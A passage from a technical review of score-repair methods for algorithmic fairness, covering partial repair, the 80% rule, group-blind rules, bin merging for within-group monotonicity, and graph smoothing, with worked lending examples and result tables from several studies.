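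Their 0.8 refers to a group's share of the people selected divided by its share of everyone, which equals the group's selection rate divided by the overall rate. The tables above divide by the best-off group's rate instead. The overall rate can never exceed that rate, so their measure is easier to pass. When the bank lends to a quarter of applicants, their measure equals θ, so it reaches 0.8 at θ = 0.8, where the selection-rate ratio is only 0.67.

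The invented data held 100,000 people in six equal groups, one for each combination of two genders and three ethnicities. Scores were whole numbers from 3 to 88. Their average and spread differed by group, and three groups were at a disadvantage. Zehlike and colleagues repaired every group at the same strength and checked the list at every thousandth position. The table gives the position from which each disadvantaged group reached 0.8.

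| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 3 (least disadvantaged) | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Group 5 | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Group 6 (most disadvantaged) | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |
| Largest loss in NDCG | almost none | 3.9% | 10.1% |

Half-strength repair hardly moved any of these positions, which fits the bank's example, where the ratio at θ = 0.5 is only a third for the top quarter. In theory, full repair (θ = 1) should give every group a sixth of the places at every position. Yet group 6, which needed repair most, fell short of 80% of that share until the list covered 91% of the population. Zehlike and colleagues attribute such failures to groups that are small or have little variation in some score range, where whole-number bins poorly approximate the smooth distributions in the theorem.

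The same weakness makes the method unfit for short lists. At θ = 0, it lost a quarter of the top 2,000. The errors began at around position 1,000 and shrank beyond position 5,000, where the overlap with the raw list stayed above 89%. The paper recommends using the raw scores at θ = 0.

The second test used records of 21,792 law students from the 1990s. The raw score was each student's result on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, which ran from 11 to 48 in these data. Zehlike and colleagues tried only θ = 0 and θ = 1 and looked mainly at Black students, who made up less than 6% of the total and had clearly lower scores than other groups. With θ = 0, these students did not reach 0.8 until position 21,300. With full repair (θ = 1), they were above 0.8 at position 100, from 400 to 600, from 1,200 to 6,500, and from 7,600 onward, but fell below it in between.

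For a law school class of 500, the measure rose from less than 0.2 to about 1, which means going from fewer than six Black students to nearly 30. The largest loss in NDCG was 1.2%, at position 1,500. But the short-list problem appeared here too, since at θ = 0 only 72% of the top 600 on the repaired list belonged there. The group is also so small that a single student changes the measure by at least 0.17 at position 100, so the dips and recoveries may be partly chance. There are no results for these students at an intermediate θ, so we can't tell from this test how much repair an admissions office would need to reach 0.8.

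### Income predictions for California

More recently, Wang and colleagues tested intermediate repair strengths on data from the 2018 American Community Survey, a yearly census survey. They selected 207,019 Californian adults with jobs and income, and trained a model to predict the logarithm of income from nine characteristics, such as age, education and working hours. They used race only to define the groups and choose the repair map, not as an input to the model. They trained the model on 40% of the records, fitted the repair on 30%, and tested on the rest.

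Before the repair, predictions for White and non-White people of equal rank differed by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20% in income. The model explained 58.2% of the variation in log income. Full repair removed more than 90% of the gap and lowered the explained share by 0.78 percentage points. Halving the gap avoided about 61% of that loss with either soft-thresholding or shrinkage. The θ² formula predicts 75%. Part of the shortfall comes from the software, which returned the original predictions when no repair was needed but rebuilt every prediction from estimated ranks whenever it made any repair. This rebuilding accounted for about a tenth of the loss from full repair. Without it, halving the gap would have avoided 69% of the loss.

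The three-group version compared 172,850 White, Black and Asian adults. The largest gap was always between Black and Asian adults, although three quarters of the sample was White. A lender who compared each minority only with the majority would have missed that gap. Full repair cut the largest gap by 71%, from 0.279 to 0.082, and lowered the explained share by 0.99 percentage points.

These increases in average prediction error are small, but the study did not apply a cutoff to the incomes. It also used a single split of the data, and Wang and colleagues entered categories such as occupation as plain code numbers, which can hurt the model. Their simulations come closer to testing decisions. In one, with 4,000 simulated people in two groups, they clipped the scores of a yes-or-no model and counted the correct decisions. Reducing the largest gap by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%,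 while fitting exact parity lowered it to 70.2%. In another, three groups made up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. Halving the original gap moved the smallest group's scores almost three times as far as the largest group's, because the method minimises the average change over everyone.

### Changing the trade-off after training

Partial repair lets the bank adjust θ at any time without changing the model. The usual criticism is that building fairness into training gives more accuracy for the same disparity. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to get both advantages by training the model so that later adjustment works better.

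They build on FairBayes, a 2024 method that adjusts the cutoffs instead of the scores. Suppose each score is a person's true chance of repaying. Then the most accurate rule lends to everyone above 1/2. To shrink the difference in selection rates, the best rule moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions, to

1/2 − t/(2w_A) and 1/2 + t/(2w_B)

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the population. A computer search finds the smallest t that keeps the difference within the tolerance. If the bank reads its scores as percentages, the starting cutoff of 50 accepts 25% of A and 67% of B. A tolerated difference of 10 percentage points gives cutoffs of 42.4 and 57.6, which accept 44% and 54%. Full parity takes 40 and 60.

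Moving the cutoffs back from full parity improves accuracy by changing the decisions for people between the old and new cutoffs. If an A applicant has a 41% chance of repaying, refusing her is right 59% of the time and accepting her is right 41% of the time, so refusing her adds 0.18 to the expected number of correct decisions. For an applicant at 49%, the gain would be only 0.02. A small relaxation therefore recovers the most accuracy when many people's scores are close to the full-parity cutoffs. Sakata and Fukuchi train the model to produce such scores by penalizing their distance from those cutoffs, while a second part of the training keeps the scores predictive. The user then sets the tolerance as in FairBayes.

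They tested the method on two sets of face photographs, a set of US income records and a set of criminal justice records, with ten tolerance levels and five runs each. They compared whole trade-off curves by the area each covers on a graph of accuracy and disparity, where a larger area is better.

| Data | FairBayes | Sakata and Fukuchi | Best method that retrains for each tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
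| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult (income) | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

Their method beat plain cutoff adjustment on all four datasets and retraining on two. On the income records, the improvement of 0.016 is less than half the variation between runs of about 0.04. The clearest gain is on CelebA, so the case for special training is weaker for tabular data like a bank's. Plain adjustment of the income model also did better than retraining. A bank that buys its scores could not use the new method, because the method changes how the model is trained. It also adjusts decisions for two groups at only one cutoff, so it does not provide parity if a bank changes how many loans it makes.

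### Language models that screen job applicants

Sakata and Fukuchi motivate their work with a company that runs a large language model and faces stricter guidelines months after launch, when retraining would cost too much. This could happen in job screening, where several recent tests have measured language models against the 0.8 mark.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), the best general-purpose model, DeepSeek R1, had a ratio of 0.81 between racial groups, and Llama 3.1 405B had 0.67. When the test combined race and gender, every general-purpose model fell below 0.8, and the lowest ratio was 0.62. A purpose-built hiring model called Match Score stayed above 0.9 without any later adjustment to its scores. These models are now more than a year old. The margins of error were also wide. DeepSeek R1's race result had a margin of 0.04, so its true ratio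 could easily be below the 0.8 threshold.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzed a 2024 study of résumé screening by Wilson and Caliskan. Using the 80% rule to judge harm, it estimated that harm occurred in 54% to 57% of screening scenarios. That range reflects only sampling error. According to the reanalysis, the larger uncertainty is how employers use such models.

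Whether score repair could close these gaps depends partly on the kind of output. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call an applicant back, and allowed only "yes" or "no". It used 24,024 pairs of profiles to compare races and 48,048 to compare genders. Score repair cannot work on such answers, because everyone who gets a "yes" has the same rank. An employer would have to ask for a number instead. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) asked for scores from 1 to 100 and measured how often each group's résumés reached the top score for a job. These scores can still contain many ties at the top, which a repair can only break at random.

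The same test was designed so that individual and group fairness don't conflict. For each job it used 41 versions of a résumé with the same job-relevant content, 40 of which carried subtle social and cultural markers. All 41 should tie for the top score, so treating equal applicants equally also treats the groups equally. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) had a similar advantage, because the unbiased scores in its data were balanced between men and women. An employer can't assume this balance among real applicants, and must decide how much of any gap in scores is bias before choosing θ.

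The gaps also shift with how the employer sets up the model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates. The models chose women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, they favoured White over Black applicants when they could decline to choose, in contrast to when they had to pick someone. The size of the gaps varied with the model, the job and whether the model could abstain. An employer who fitted a repair to one model and one kind of job would need to fit it again after changing either, because a θ that reached 0.8 before the change might not reach it afterwards.

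## Keeping the order of people within a group

Full and partial repair both match ranks, so neither puts an applicant in group A behind another group A applicant whom she outscored. How much this protects her depends on whether the raw scores ranked the two correctly. Only outcome monotonicity within groups, which means that higher scorers are at least as likely to repay, guarantees a correct ranking.

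### When the raw order is wrong

Take a separate pool of 200 applicants, each with a score of either 50 or 60.

| Group | Score 50 | Score 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 80 repay (45%) | 8 of 20 repay (40%) |
| B | 14 of 20 repay (70%) | 52 of 80 repay (65%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 repay (50%) | 60 of 100 repay (60%) |

The scores are calibrated, since 50% of people scored 50 repay and 60% of people scored 60 do. Yet within both A and B, people scored 50 repay more often than people scored 60. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the score mostly reflects which group a person belongs to. B's members repay more often than A's at both scores, and they hold most of the 60s. A lender who sets the cutoff at 55 therefore accepts the members of each group who repay less often, even though accepted applicants overall repay at the 60% rate their score predicts.

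Okati and colleagues study models that shortlist job candidates, and they prove that any cutoff between two such scores rejects people who are more likely to be qualified than others it accepts from the same group. They worry that a minority's best candidates then never reach the next stage of selection.

Matching ranks cannot fix this, because a strictly increasing map only relabels the scores. The lender could swap A's two scores, but applicants who scored 60 would then rank below people they had outscored, which breaks within-group monotonicity. Giving everyone in A the same score is the only option that satisfies both requirements.

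### Repairs that reorder people

Some repairs change the raw order even where it was right. Feldman and colleagues give two ways to partially repair a column of data. One is the mixture of raw and fully repaired values that the Continuous Fairness Algorithm also uses. It requires that any number be an acceptable value, which is awkward for a column such as number of children. The other, *combinatorial repair*, uses only values that already occur in the data. For each person, it takes the value that each group has at her within-group rank and sorts these values into a list. It then moves her value part of the way to the middle of the list, by a number of places rounded down to a whole number.

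Suppose there are five groups and the strength is one half. Two members of A have almost the same rank:

| | Lower-ranked member of A | Higher-ranked member of A |
|---|---|---|
| Her value | 60 | 61 |
| Other groups' values at her rank | 10, 20, 30, 58 | 11, 21, 31, 70 |
| Her place in the list | 5th | 4th |
| Her new place | 4th | 3rd (3.5, rounded down) |
| Her repaired value | 58 | 31 |

Another group overtook A between the two ranks, so the second woman started one place lower in her list and lost 30 points to a colleague with a slightly lower value.

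Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals can happen. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a stronger combinatorial repair always makes the data fairer. A half-strength repair need not bring the distributions halfway to parity. The method has little to offer the bank, because with two groups the list holds only two scores, which leaves no room for a partial move.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, had a better reason for giving up the order. They ask how well an observer could guess people's groups from the repaired data. With the best possible guess, the error rate averaged over two groups is

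½ · (1 − total variation between the groups)

A mixture can change everyone's score a lot without reducing the total variation, the share of people whose scores would have to change for parity. If A's scores ran from 20 to 30 and B's from 60 to 70, then at θ = 0.5 they would run from 30 to 40 and from 50 to 60, and the observer would still guess every person's group correctly. The distributions start to overlap only when θ passes 0.75. The further apart the groups' original scores are, the closer this threshold is to full repair.

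*Random repair* gives each person her fully repaired score with probability θ and her raw score otherwise. The total variation between the groups is then at most 1 − θ, however far apart they started. In the example, with θ = 0.5 and a cutoff of 45, random repair would accept a quarter of A and three quarters of B, while the mixture would accept nobody from A and everyone from B.

The coin toss can make the order of people within a group arbitrary. When θ is 0.5, the mixture gives two of the bank's A applicants with scores of 40 and 45 new scores of 45 and 50.6. With the coin, there is a one-in-four chance that the first moves to 50 while the second stays at 45. Two A applicants who both scored 40 can also end up 10 points apart. An applicant's average score over many tosses would equal their score under the mixture, but each applicant gets only one toss. The mean squared change is also larger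 with the coin, at θ · U instead of θ² · U, which for the bank is 54.2 instead of 27.1.

The bank would gain almost nothing in return, because its groups already overlap. If it lends to the top quarter of applicants, it selects 13% of A and 37% of B with random repair at θ = 0.5, compared with 12.5% and 37.5% with the mixture.

### Rules that cannot see the group

Almost every repair so far uses the applicant's group to score her. A common alternative uses groups only during training, to push the model's decisions towards parity. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods *disparate learning processes*. Because the trained model scores people without using their groups, it can favour A only through characteristics that are more common in A.

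Suppose the bank does not know who belongs to A, but knows that three quarters of A and one quarter of B live in the north of the city, regardless of score. It wants to close the 20-point gap between the groups' average scores by giving northerners a bonus. A bonus of b points raises A's average by 0.75b and B's by 0.25b, so it narrows the gap by 0.5b, and closing the gap takes 40 points. If the best applicant in A, with a score of 60, lives outside the north, an A applicant in the north with a score of 21 now ranks higher, with 61. If the bank knew who belonged to A, it could give everyone in A 20 points and keep their order.

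Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with invented hiring data. Past employers had looked only at experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. A published training method nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were no longer hired because their hair was short, and several less experienced men with long hair were hired instead.

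They then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other data revealed little about gender. A model using those data ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time. The training method still relied on these weak clues about gender. It changed the decision for 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, five of them women whose records resembled those of men.

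*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the rule favours applicants to sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The rule therefore disadvantages women who apply to study machine learning. The paper warns that these incentives could amplify the injustice that the rule is meant to address.

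Separate cutoffs for each group avoid the problem because they accept the highest-scoring people in each group. Lipton and colleagues also prove that no group-blind rule with the same selection rates can be more accurate if the scores are true probabilities. They compared the training method with group cutoffs on five public datasets, setting the cutoffs to match the method's accuracy. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's.

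| Data | No correction | Group-blind training | Group cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee attrition | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer attrition | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

On the credit data, the training method made the ratio slightly worse and cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. These figures come from one early method that relies on approximations, so they are weak evidence of how close to parity a better group-blind method could come. The proof about accuracy does not depend on the method.

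Better methods followed, but reordering people turned out to be unavoidable. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, looked for a group-blind rule that equalises whole score distributions. Simple rules can fail completely: if the features follow bell curves with different spreads in the two groups, the only linear rule with parity gives everyone the same score. Their own construction has three steps:

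1. Sort the possible combinations of features into those more common in A, those more common in B, and those equally common in both. People in the last set keep their raw scores.
2. Look only at the surplus, meaning the extra share of A in the first set and the extra share of B in the second. The shares that the groups have in common get identical scores under any group-blind rule, so they cannot cause a disparity.
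3. Match the ranks of the two surpluses and move both to one common distribution.

The result has parity. If the common distribution is the equal-weight barycentre of the two surpluses, the mean squared change in scores is also the same in both groups. But Chzhen and Schreuder advise against using it, because members of the disadvantaged group who resemble the other group can lose points. They recommend separate rules for the groups.

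Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that every group-blind rule with parity fails to keep people in order within at least one group. They assume that the best group-blind prediction, which serves as the raw score, lacks parity, and that no combination of features reveals a person's group with certainty. If a group-blind rule reached parity and kept both groups in order, it would match ranks within each group, so a person's group and repaired score would determine her raw score. But every kind of applicant occurs in both groups, with the same raw score and the same repaired score in each, so a given repaired score must correspond to the same raw score in A and B. Since both groups have the same distribution of repaired scores, they must also have the same distribution of raw scores, which contradicts the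 first assumption.

Under their definition, a tie between people with different raw scores breaks the order. A constant score satisfies parity and never reverses the order of two people, but it creates such ties, so it is not a counterexample.

Divol and Gaucher also describe the most accurate group-blind rule with parity for two groups. It depends only on a person's raw score and Δ, the measure of how strongly her other data point to one group, which Generali Lince and colleagues later used for partial repair. So the rule ends up estimating the group, even though it may not use it. When group labels are available, one repaired score gives the best decisions at every cutoff. A single score may not do this for group-blind rules, because the best rule for a strict cutoff sometimes accepts a person whom the best rule for a lenient cutoff refuses.

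*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) reduces computing a good group-blind rule to minimising a smooth convex function, which computers can do efficiently. The method learns from records without known outcomes and does not need to keep them in memory. However, Divol and Gaucher's proof still applies to the resulting rule.

### Merging scores until the order is right

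Okati and colleagues use a group-blind repair to correct a wrong raw order. Their method needs past applicants' groups and outcomes to design the repair, but it does not need a new applicant's group to score her. It does not aim for parity, so it can leave the raw order intact.

The method starts from calibrated scores with a limited number of values, or bins. It merges some bins and gives everyone in a merged bin the average score, which keeps the scores calibrated. In the pool of 200, merging the two bins gives all applicants a score of 55, which removes the reversal but also removes all the information in the scores. The aim is therefore to achieve outcome monotonicity within groups while keeping as many separate scores as possible.

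If the method may merge any bins, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to solve every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof uses equally large bins in which the two groups' repayment rates always add up to 100%, so if 30% of A repay, 70% of B do. The rates still add up to 100% after bins are merged. If A repays more often in one merged bin than in another, B repays less often there, so one of the groups must be out of order. Two merged bins can therefore stay separate only if A's repayment rate is exactly the same in both. Finding the best merger thus means deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two parts with equal averages, which Okati and colleagues prove is hard.

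Free merging can also change the order of people. If the bank merged the applicants at 40 and 60 but left those at 50 alone, somebody would usually overtake a person with a higher raw score. Okati and colleagues therefore merge only neighbouring bins, which guarantees that no two people swap places. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to do this with n bins, or about 550 billion for 40 bins, so trying them all is impractical.

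The obvious shortcut is an old statistical method called *pool adjacent violators*. Whenever two neighbouring bins are in the wrong order for some group, it merges them, and it repeats this until no violation remains. It always ends with a correct order but may merge more than necessary. Okati and colleagues show this with three bins, here with repayment rates filled in and equal numbers of A and B in every bin:

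| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's repayment rate | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B's repayment rate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Score | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A's rate falls from bin 1 to bin 2, so the shortcut merges them. The merged bin has rates of 30% for A and 40% for B. B's rate then falls to 20% in bin 3, so the shortcut merges that bin too, and everyone gets a score of 40. Leaving bin 1 alone and merging bins 2 and 3 would have been better. A's rate would then rise from 40% to 50% and B's from 20% to 40%, giving two scores, 30 and 45. Starting from the top would find this solution, but it fails in mirror-image examples.

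Their exact method is a *dynamic programme*, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the full answer from them. For every possible last merged bin, it finds the best way to arrange the bins below it and stores only that. In the example it works like this:

1. For bin 1 alone, there is one arrangement, with one score.
2. For bins 1 and 2, keeping them apart fails because of A, so the only arrangement merges them.
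3. For all three bins, the last merged bin can be 3 alone, 2 and 3 together, or all three. Bin 3 alone would have to follow the merged bins 1 and 2, which fails because of B. Bins 2 and 3 together can follow bin 1, which gives two scores and wins.

At each step, the programme only needs to compare neighbouring merged bins, because if each one is in order with the next, they all are. The amount of computation grows with n³ times the number of groups, which a computer can easily handle even with hundreds of bins.

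A decision maker can also accept small reversals to keep more scores. Okati and colleagues add a tolerance τ for each group, which allows people with a higher score to be less likely to qualify than people with a lower score, by up to τ. They state that the programme then respects this limit for every pair of scores, but it checks only neighbouring pairs, and small reversals can add up. Suppose A's repayment rate falls from 50% to 40% to 30% over three bins while B's rises from 20% to 40% to 60%. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, every neighbouring pair passes and the programme keeps all three scores. Yet A's lowest scorers repay 20 percentage points more often than its highest scorers. To guarantee the limit, a bank would have to check all pairs.

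### How often reversals occur, and what the correction costs

Okati and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on US Census survey data covering about 3.2 million people. Their model predicted whether a person had a job, which stood in for being qualified, with about 74% accuracy. They trained it on 100,000 people and used another 50,000 to sort its scores into calibrated bins of equal size. In separate runs, they defined the groups by citizenship, race, gender and disability.

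Okati and colleagues counted a person as exposed if some higher-scoring bin had a lower employment rate among members of that person's own group. With 15 bins, more than 30% of non-citizens were exposed, and almost nobody born in the US was. The overall share of people exposed rose with the number of bins, from below 5% with up to 10 bins to more than 12% with 40, whichever trait defined the groups. Finer scores generally make a calibrated model more accurate, so they suggest that greater accuracy may reduce fairness within groups.

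Part of this pattern may be chance. In a sample of 50,000, a group that makes up 5% of the population has only about 170 members in each of 15 bins, so its measured employment rate could easily be off by 4 percentage points. With 40 bins it has about 60 members per bin, and the typical error is 6 points. Errors of that size create apparent reversals between neighbouring bins, mostly in small groups and when there are many bins, which matches the test results. The measure also counts a drop of one point as much as a drop of thirty. The 30% is therefore better evidence that minorities are more exposed to unreliable rankings than it is of how many people a wrong order seriously harms.

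To measure the effect of merging scores, the researchers drew 100 pools of 100 people and built the shortest list from each pool that was expected to contain at least five qualified people. They added people in ranked order until the sum of their scores, read as probabilities, reached five. Merged scores produced slightly longer lists than the original scores because coarser scores identify the best candidates less precisely. The dynamic programme kept more separate scores than pool adjacent violators and produced shorter lists.

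An employer who uses merged scores therefore has to interview a few more people. Okati and colleagues consider this fair because it moves the burden of a poor model from the applicants to the employer. They advise reconsidering the model if merging leaves very few distinct scores, which is sound advice. But some applicants still bear part of the burden. Merging gives a strong candidate the same score as weaker ones from neighboring bins, and if the cutoff falls on that score, a random draw decides who gets on the list.

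Merged scores can still mean different things in different groups. After the merger in the three-bin example, 50% of people with a score of 45 repay in group A, compared with 40% in group B. Okati and colleagues found large differences like this in the census data and recommend separate cutoffs for each group. In most of their experiments, it was impossible to merge bins so that each score meant the same in every group. Where they relaxed this requirement, few distinct scores remained.

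They leave combining their method with group fairness to future work, but for full repair the bank should clearly merge bins first and match ranks afterwards. Rank matching keeps each group's merged bins in order, so A's applicants with higher repaired scores still repay at least as often. Parity then requires breaking the many ties at random.

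## Repairs that start from pairs of similar people

The repairs described so far use people's scores and, in most cases, their groups. A decision maker who cares mainly about individual fairness can instead start from information about which people are similar in the ways that matter for the decision, and move their scores closer together.

### Smoothing scores over a graph

Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, represent people as a graph in which links join similar people. Each link has a weight W_ij, which is larger the more alike persons i and j are. If the decision maker has a measure of distance between people, the weight shrinks as the distance grows and drops to 0 beyond a threshold τ. If she has only an annotator's judgments of which pairs are similar, the weight is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest.

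Write s_i for a person's raw score and f_i for the repaired one. The repair minimises

(sum over people of (f_i − s_i)²) + λ · (sum over pairs of W_ij · (f_i − f_j)²)

The first part keeps scores near their raw values, and the second penalises differences between linked people. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each f_i is zero, which gives

(f_i − s_i) + λ · (sum over j of W_ij · (f_i − f_j)) = 0

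Solving for f_i shows that each repaired score is a weighted average of the person's own raw score and her neighbours' repaired scores:

f_i = (s_i + λ · sum of W_ij f_j) / (1 + λ · sum of W_ij)

Each person has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution, f = (I + λL)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix and L is the *graph Laplacian*. L has each person's total link weight on its diagonal and the negative link weights everywhere else.

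Take three of the bank's applicants. Ana is in group A and has a raw score of 24, while Beth and Bob are in group B and have 64 and 56. Beth's finances resemble both Ana's and Bob's, but Ana's and Bob's are not alike, so there are two links, each with weight 1. At λ = 1 the equations are

2·Ana − Beth = 24

3·Beth − Ana − Bob = 64

2·Bob − Beth = 56

and the repaired scores are 38 for Ana, 52 for Beth and 54 for Bob.

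| λ | Ana (A) | Beth (B) | Bob (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 64 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 30.6 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| 1 | 38 | 52 | 54 |
| 3 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| 9 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| No limit | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Like θ, λ is a single number whose lowest value leaves the raw scores unchanged, but raising λ moves everyone in a connected cluster towards the cluster's average score. If the graph has several clusters, each settles on its own average, and the averages and the mix of groups need not be the same across clusters.

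Smoothing can also break within-group monotonicity, which rank matching always preserves. Beth starts 8 points ahead of Bob but falls behind him once λ passes 1/3, because she has a link to Ana and he does not.

For large datasets, Petersen and colleagues apply the averaging formula to one batch of people after another until the scores settle, which avoids inverting the matrix. To score a new applicant, they apply the formula once and leave everyone else's score unchanged. Her repaired score therefore depends on who applied before her.

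### When smoothing narrows the gap between groups

Adding up the equations for all members of A shows when smoothing helps the group. Each link inside A appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

rise in A's total score = λ · (sum over links between A and B of W_ij · (f_j − f_i))

where i is the A member and j the B member. A gains only from links to B members whose repaired scores are still higher. Links to B members with lower scores pull A down, so smoothing can even widen the gap.

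Suppose the bank's two groups have the same number of members, and consider three ways of linking them:

| Whom the bank links | Gap between group averages at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A applicant with the B applicant of the same rank | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Applicants with equal raw scores | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Members of the same group only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

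If the links join applicants of equal rank, smoothing divides the gap in each pair by 1 + 2λ and leaves the pair's average unchanged. This is partial repair at strength θ = 2λ / (1 + 2λ), so the Continuous Fairness Algorithm is a special case of graph smoothing when the groups are the same size. If the links join applicants with equal raw scores, the penalty is zero and smoothing changes no scores, whatever the value of λ. If the bank also linked applicants a few points apart, the links would form a chain from the lowest score to the highest. A large enough λ would then bring every score close to 50, producing parity only because the scores would no longer distinguish applicants.

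The gap between groups A and B narrows if the similarity measure ignores the features that separate the groups and so links A applicants with B applicants who outscore them. If the measure includes those features, or uses the raw score that depends on them, the gap stays.

### Tests on names, biographies and comments

Petersen and colleagues' first test used a measure that ignores features linked to group. A neural network trained to rate words as positive or negative also gave people's names different ratings, and the average differed between typically Caucasian and typically African-American names. The researchers used a separate list of names to learn a distance under which all names lie close together, then smoothed the ratings of 663 ordinary words and 94 names. The names' ratings moved closer together, and the gap between the two ethnic groups shrank. If all names get nearly the same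 rating, the averages of any two sets of names must be nearly equal too.

They compared smoothing with the closest set of ratings that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair, as Dwork and colleagues' definition requires. With 757 items, that means 286,146 conditions. Computing those ratings took seven minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. Smoothing was also much fairer at the same accuracy. In one comparison, the strict method was 89.4% accurate and smoothing was 95% accurate. Smoothing violated many of the strict conditions, but almost only for pairs that were far apart and never for a pair of names.

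Most of the loss under the strict method thus came from conditions on dissimilar people. Petersen and colleagues call the weaker requirement *local individual fairness*. They traced the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by varying the threshold τ, so the trade-off depends on who counts as a neighbour as well as on λ.

A second version of the penalty corrects for how crowded each part of the graph is. The plain version smooths more strongly where there are many similar people, and may leave people in sparse regions almost untouched. In the test on names, the plain version made the ratings more uniform overall, while the corrected version left a smaller gap between the ethnic groups. A bank whose minority applicants have few close neighbours has reason to prefer the corrected version.

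The other two tests used BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict a person's occupation from a short biography and to detect toxic comments. A prediction counted as consistent if it stayed the same when the researchers changed certain words in the text. They swapped gender pronouns and names in the biographies, and tried each of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "muslim", in the comments. Balanced accuracy weights every class equally. SenSeI is a training method that adds a fairness penalty.

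| Task | Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | No repair | 84.6% | 94.2% |
| Occupation | Smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| Occupation | SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Toxic comments | No repair | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Toxic comments | Smoothing | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Toxic comments | SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% |

Smoothing gave more consistent predictions on both tasks, but the prediction for one comment in six still changed with the identity word. The comparison is also uneven, because SenSeI needs access to the model's parameters while smoothing needs a batch of cases to repair together. These figures are from 2021, and neither task included a measurement of gaps between groups of people.

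### Averaging over both values of the protected trait

Swapping a pronoun creates an artificial counterpart for a person: someone identical except for the protected trait. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, build a repair on this idea for models that take the trait as an input. They score each person twice, once as a member of each group, and average the results:

repaired score = ½ · (score as a member of A + score as a member of B)

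After the repair, two people who differ only in group get the same score. The bank must be able to query the model with both group values, but it does not need to know an applicant's group. The repair changes each person's score by exactly half of her *flip gap*, the difference between the model's scores for her under the two group values.

Suppose the bank's model adds 10 points for membership of B and bases the rest of the score on the applicant's finances. Averaging adds 5 points to every score in A and takes 5 from every score in B, so the group averages move from 40 and 60 to 45 and 55. The remaining 10-point gap comes from differences in finances, which averaging does not change. An A applicant and a B applicant who both had a raw score of 50 now get 55 and 45, because the A applicant had better finances and reached 50 without the bonus.

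Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging gives parity if the other features are independent of group, a condition that rarely holds for real applicants. They tested nine combinations of data and model. The trait was sex in the income data, race in the records of criminal defendants, and age in the German credit data. The table shows the difference in selection rates, in percentage points, before and after averaging.

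| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| Criminal justice | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German credit | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Averaging reduced the gap by 5% to 53% but never eliminated it, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. The random forest on income data barely changed, probably because marital status and other features gave it enough information about sex. A model that never uses the trait gives the same score for either value of the trait, so averaging the two scores has no effect.

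Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining gap in error rates is at most half the average flip gap. This cannot be true in general, because a model that ignores the trait has a flip gap of zero, yet its error rates can still differ between groups if its other inputs do. Averaging can also reorder members of a group when the flip gap varies from person to person. For example, an A applicant who scores 50 under either group falls behind another A applicant who scores 48 as a member of A and 60 as a member of B, since the second applicant's average is 54.

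### Matching each person with a counterpart

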